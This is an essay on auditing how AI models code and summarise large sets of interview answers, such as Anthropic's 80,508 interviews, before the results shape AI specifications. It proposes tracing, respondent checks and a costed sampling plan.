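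Tracing would also settle questions about published findings. In its report on the 80,508 interviews, Anthropic writes that about 11% of people had no worries about AI, and that this group "tended to" regard the technology as neutral, "comparing it to electricity or the internet". Read literally, this means that respondents made the comparison themselves, but the passage gives no quotation or count. Many people may have mentioned electricity, or a few may have done so and the phrase seemed to sum up the rest. Claude could also have introduced the comparison, either as the interviewer or when it processed the answers.

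The literal reading is plausible. In the published results of an earlier pilot, an office assistant called AI "a tool to me like a computer was". Someone with access to the transcripts could check fairly quickly by reading a random 300 interviews from the 11%, which is about 8,900 people. If none contained such a comparison, probably fewer than 1% of the group made one, and "tended to" would be wrong. They would also need to check who mentioned electricity first. Anyone can make this kind of check on the pilot, because Anthropic released all of its interviews.

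Uncertainty about a comparison with electricity matters little by itself, but the same uncertainty about the statement "people want AI to refer medical questions to doctors" could lead to a specification containing a rule no one asked for.

### Asking the people who testified

Only the speaker can say what an ambiguous remark meant, so respondent checks are the best way to find some distortions. These checks are easy to confuse with satisfaction surveys, such as the one Anthropic (2025) ran after its pilot interviews with 1,250 professionals. On a seven-point scale, 97.6% rated their satisfaction 5 or higher, and 97% gave at least a 5 for how well the conversation had captured their thoughts. More than 99% would recommend the format.

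These are excellent ratings for an interviewer, but they aren't evidence about the codes or the summary, because people were rating the conversation. The carer might well give the interview a 7, since she got to mention both her mother and her son. She couldn't know that a classifier would later file her under "direct medical information".

Even during an interview, a paraphrase can change what a person said without anyone correcting it. *anthropic research subject #80,508* publishes a transcript in which Claude regularly recaps what the person has said. The person wants to be "the conductor of the symphony", which Claude recaps as "the conductor and composer". Later, the person asks for improvements for less knowledgeable users and for those under 18, who should "always be protected from this kind of harm entirely". Claude recaps this as a need for protection, "especially for younger or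 less informed users". Omitting "always" and "entirely" turns an absolute demand on behalf of children into a matter of degree.

Claude never asks whether these recaps are right, so the fact that the person doesn't object is only weak evidence of approval. Nothing in the transcript shows that the recaps affected Anthropic's coding, but an interviewer could easily check them by ending with "This is what I understood. What is wrong or missing?"

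Once the analysis is finished, a developer could send each person their own answer, the codes it received and the relevant part of the summary, then ask what is missing, added or changed. Anthropic may already be able to do this by email, since the privacy terms for its more recent interviews allow it to contact participants about published findings. The email should include the original answer because most people will not remember their exact words months later. They may not have a copy either. The writer of the blog post had saved one, but the interview did not remain in their chat history.

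People also tend to approve of a polite paraphrase, so the developer needs to know how readily they notice mistakes. The developer can test this by deliberately removing a condition from some people's summaries and telling them afterwards. If 90% of people approve the accurate version and 85% approve the altered one, the 90% is weak evidence that the summaries are accurate.

Respondent checks have other limits. Those who reply may differ from those who don't, and some people will have changed their minds since they answered. Respondents can judge how the summary represents their own view, but not whether it is fair to thousands of others. If the developer has removed every link between people and their answers to protect privacy, it cannot send anyone their own answer.

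### An audit plan for 10,000 answers

Suppose a developer has 10,000 short answers about AI and medicines. Models have coded them, written a two-page summary and drafted a specification with 30 clauses. Reading every answer once, at two minutes each, would take about 330 hours. The plan below would take roughly 107 hours, though these figures are estimates.

| Step | What people do | Hours | What it would miss |
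|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Two people code 500 answers independently and a third codes 100 of them. The developer tests the model against them and corrects the common codes. | 37 | Mistakes that people and the model share, and the true size of rare views |
| Targeted reading | Read 400 answers that at least one of three models flags as conditional or cannot code, and 300 from the rest | 23 | Unflagged views, which nearly 100 people could hold even if the 300 contain none |
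| Planted views | Add 20 wordings of each of three views to a copy of the data and follow them through every stage | 5 | Views that nobody thought to plant |
| Coverage | Divide 200 people's answers into separate points and look for each point in the summary | 17 | Wrong emphasis, and rare points from the other 9,800 people |
| Tracing | Read ten source statements for each of the 30 clauses, and compare drafts written with and without the sources | 15 | Clauses that ought to exist but don't |
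| Respondent check | Ask 600 people to correct their codes and the draft, with a condition removed for some of them | 10 | People who don't reply, and changes that they don't notice |

The developer should draw the random sample before anyone adjusts the prompts, and should not use it to adjust them. Otherwise, the prompts will fit the sample better than the other answers, and the correction will be too small. It also helps to decide beforehand what result would require coding everything again, because a team that has already written its specification will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

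If only a week is available to audit a training target, targeted reading and planted views are probably the best use of the time, because a lost exception does more harm to a training target than a figure that is off by two percentage points. A much larger project would hardly need a larger audit, because the precision of a random sample depends far more on the sample's size than on the size of the collection. Longer interviews would take more time to read, but auditing a collection of 80,508 would still take a tiny fraction of the 13,400 hours needed to read them all.

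If 100 of the 10,000 people wanted the exception for teenagers, the random sample would almost certainly include at least one of them, but too few to measure how common the view was. Targeted reading might find 60 of the 100. The planted statements could then show that the model recognizes rules about age but misses remarks about sons and daughters, in which case the developer would rewrite the code's definition and run the coding again.

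The coverage check might find that the summary still leaves the exception out. After the developer restores it, tracing could confirm that the clause "Take more care with teenagers" depends on what those people said. A clause that was right about whom to treat differently but vague about how would still pass all of these checks. If shown the draft, the carer could reply that her son needs answers he can't simply act on, rather than gentler ones.
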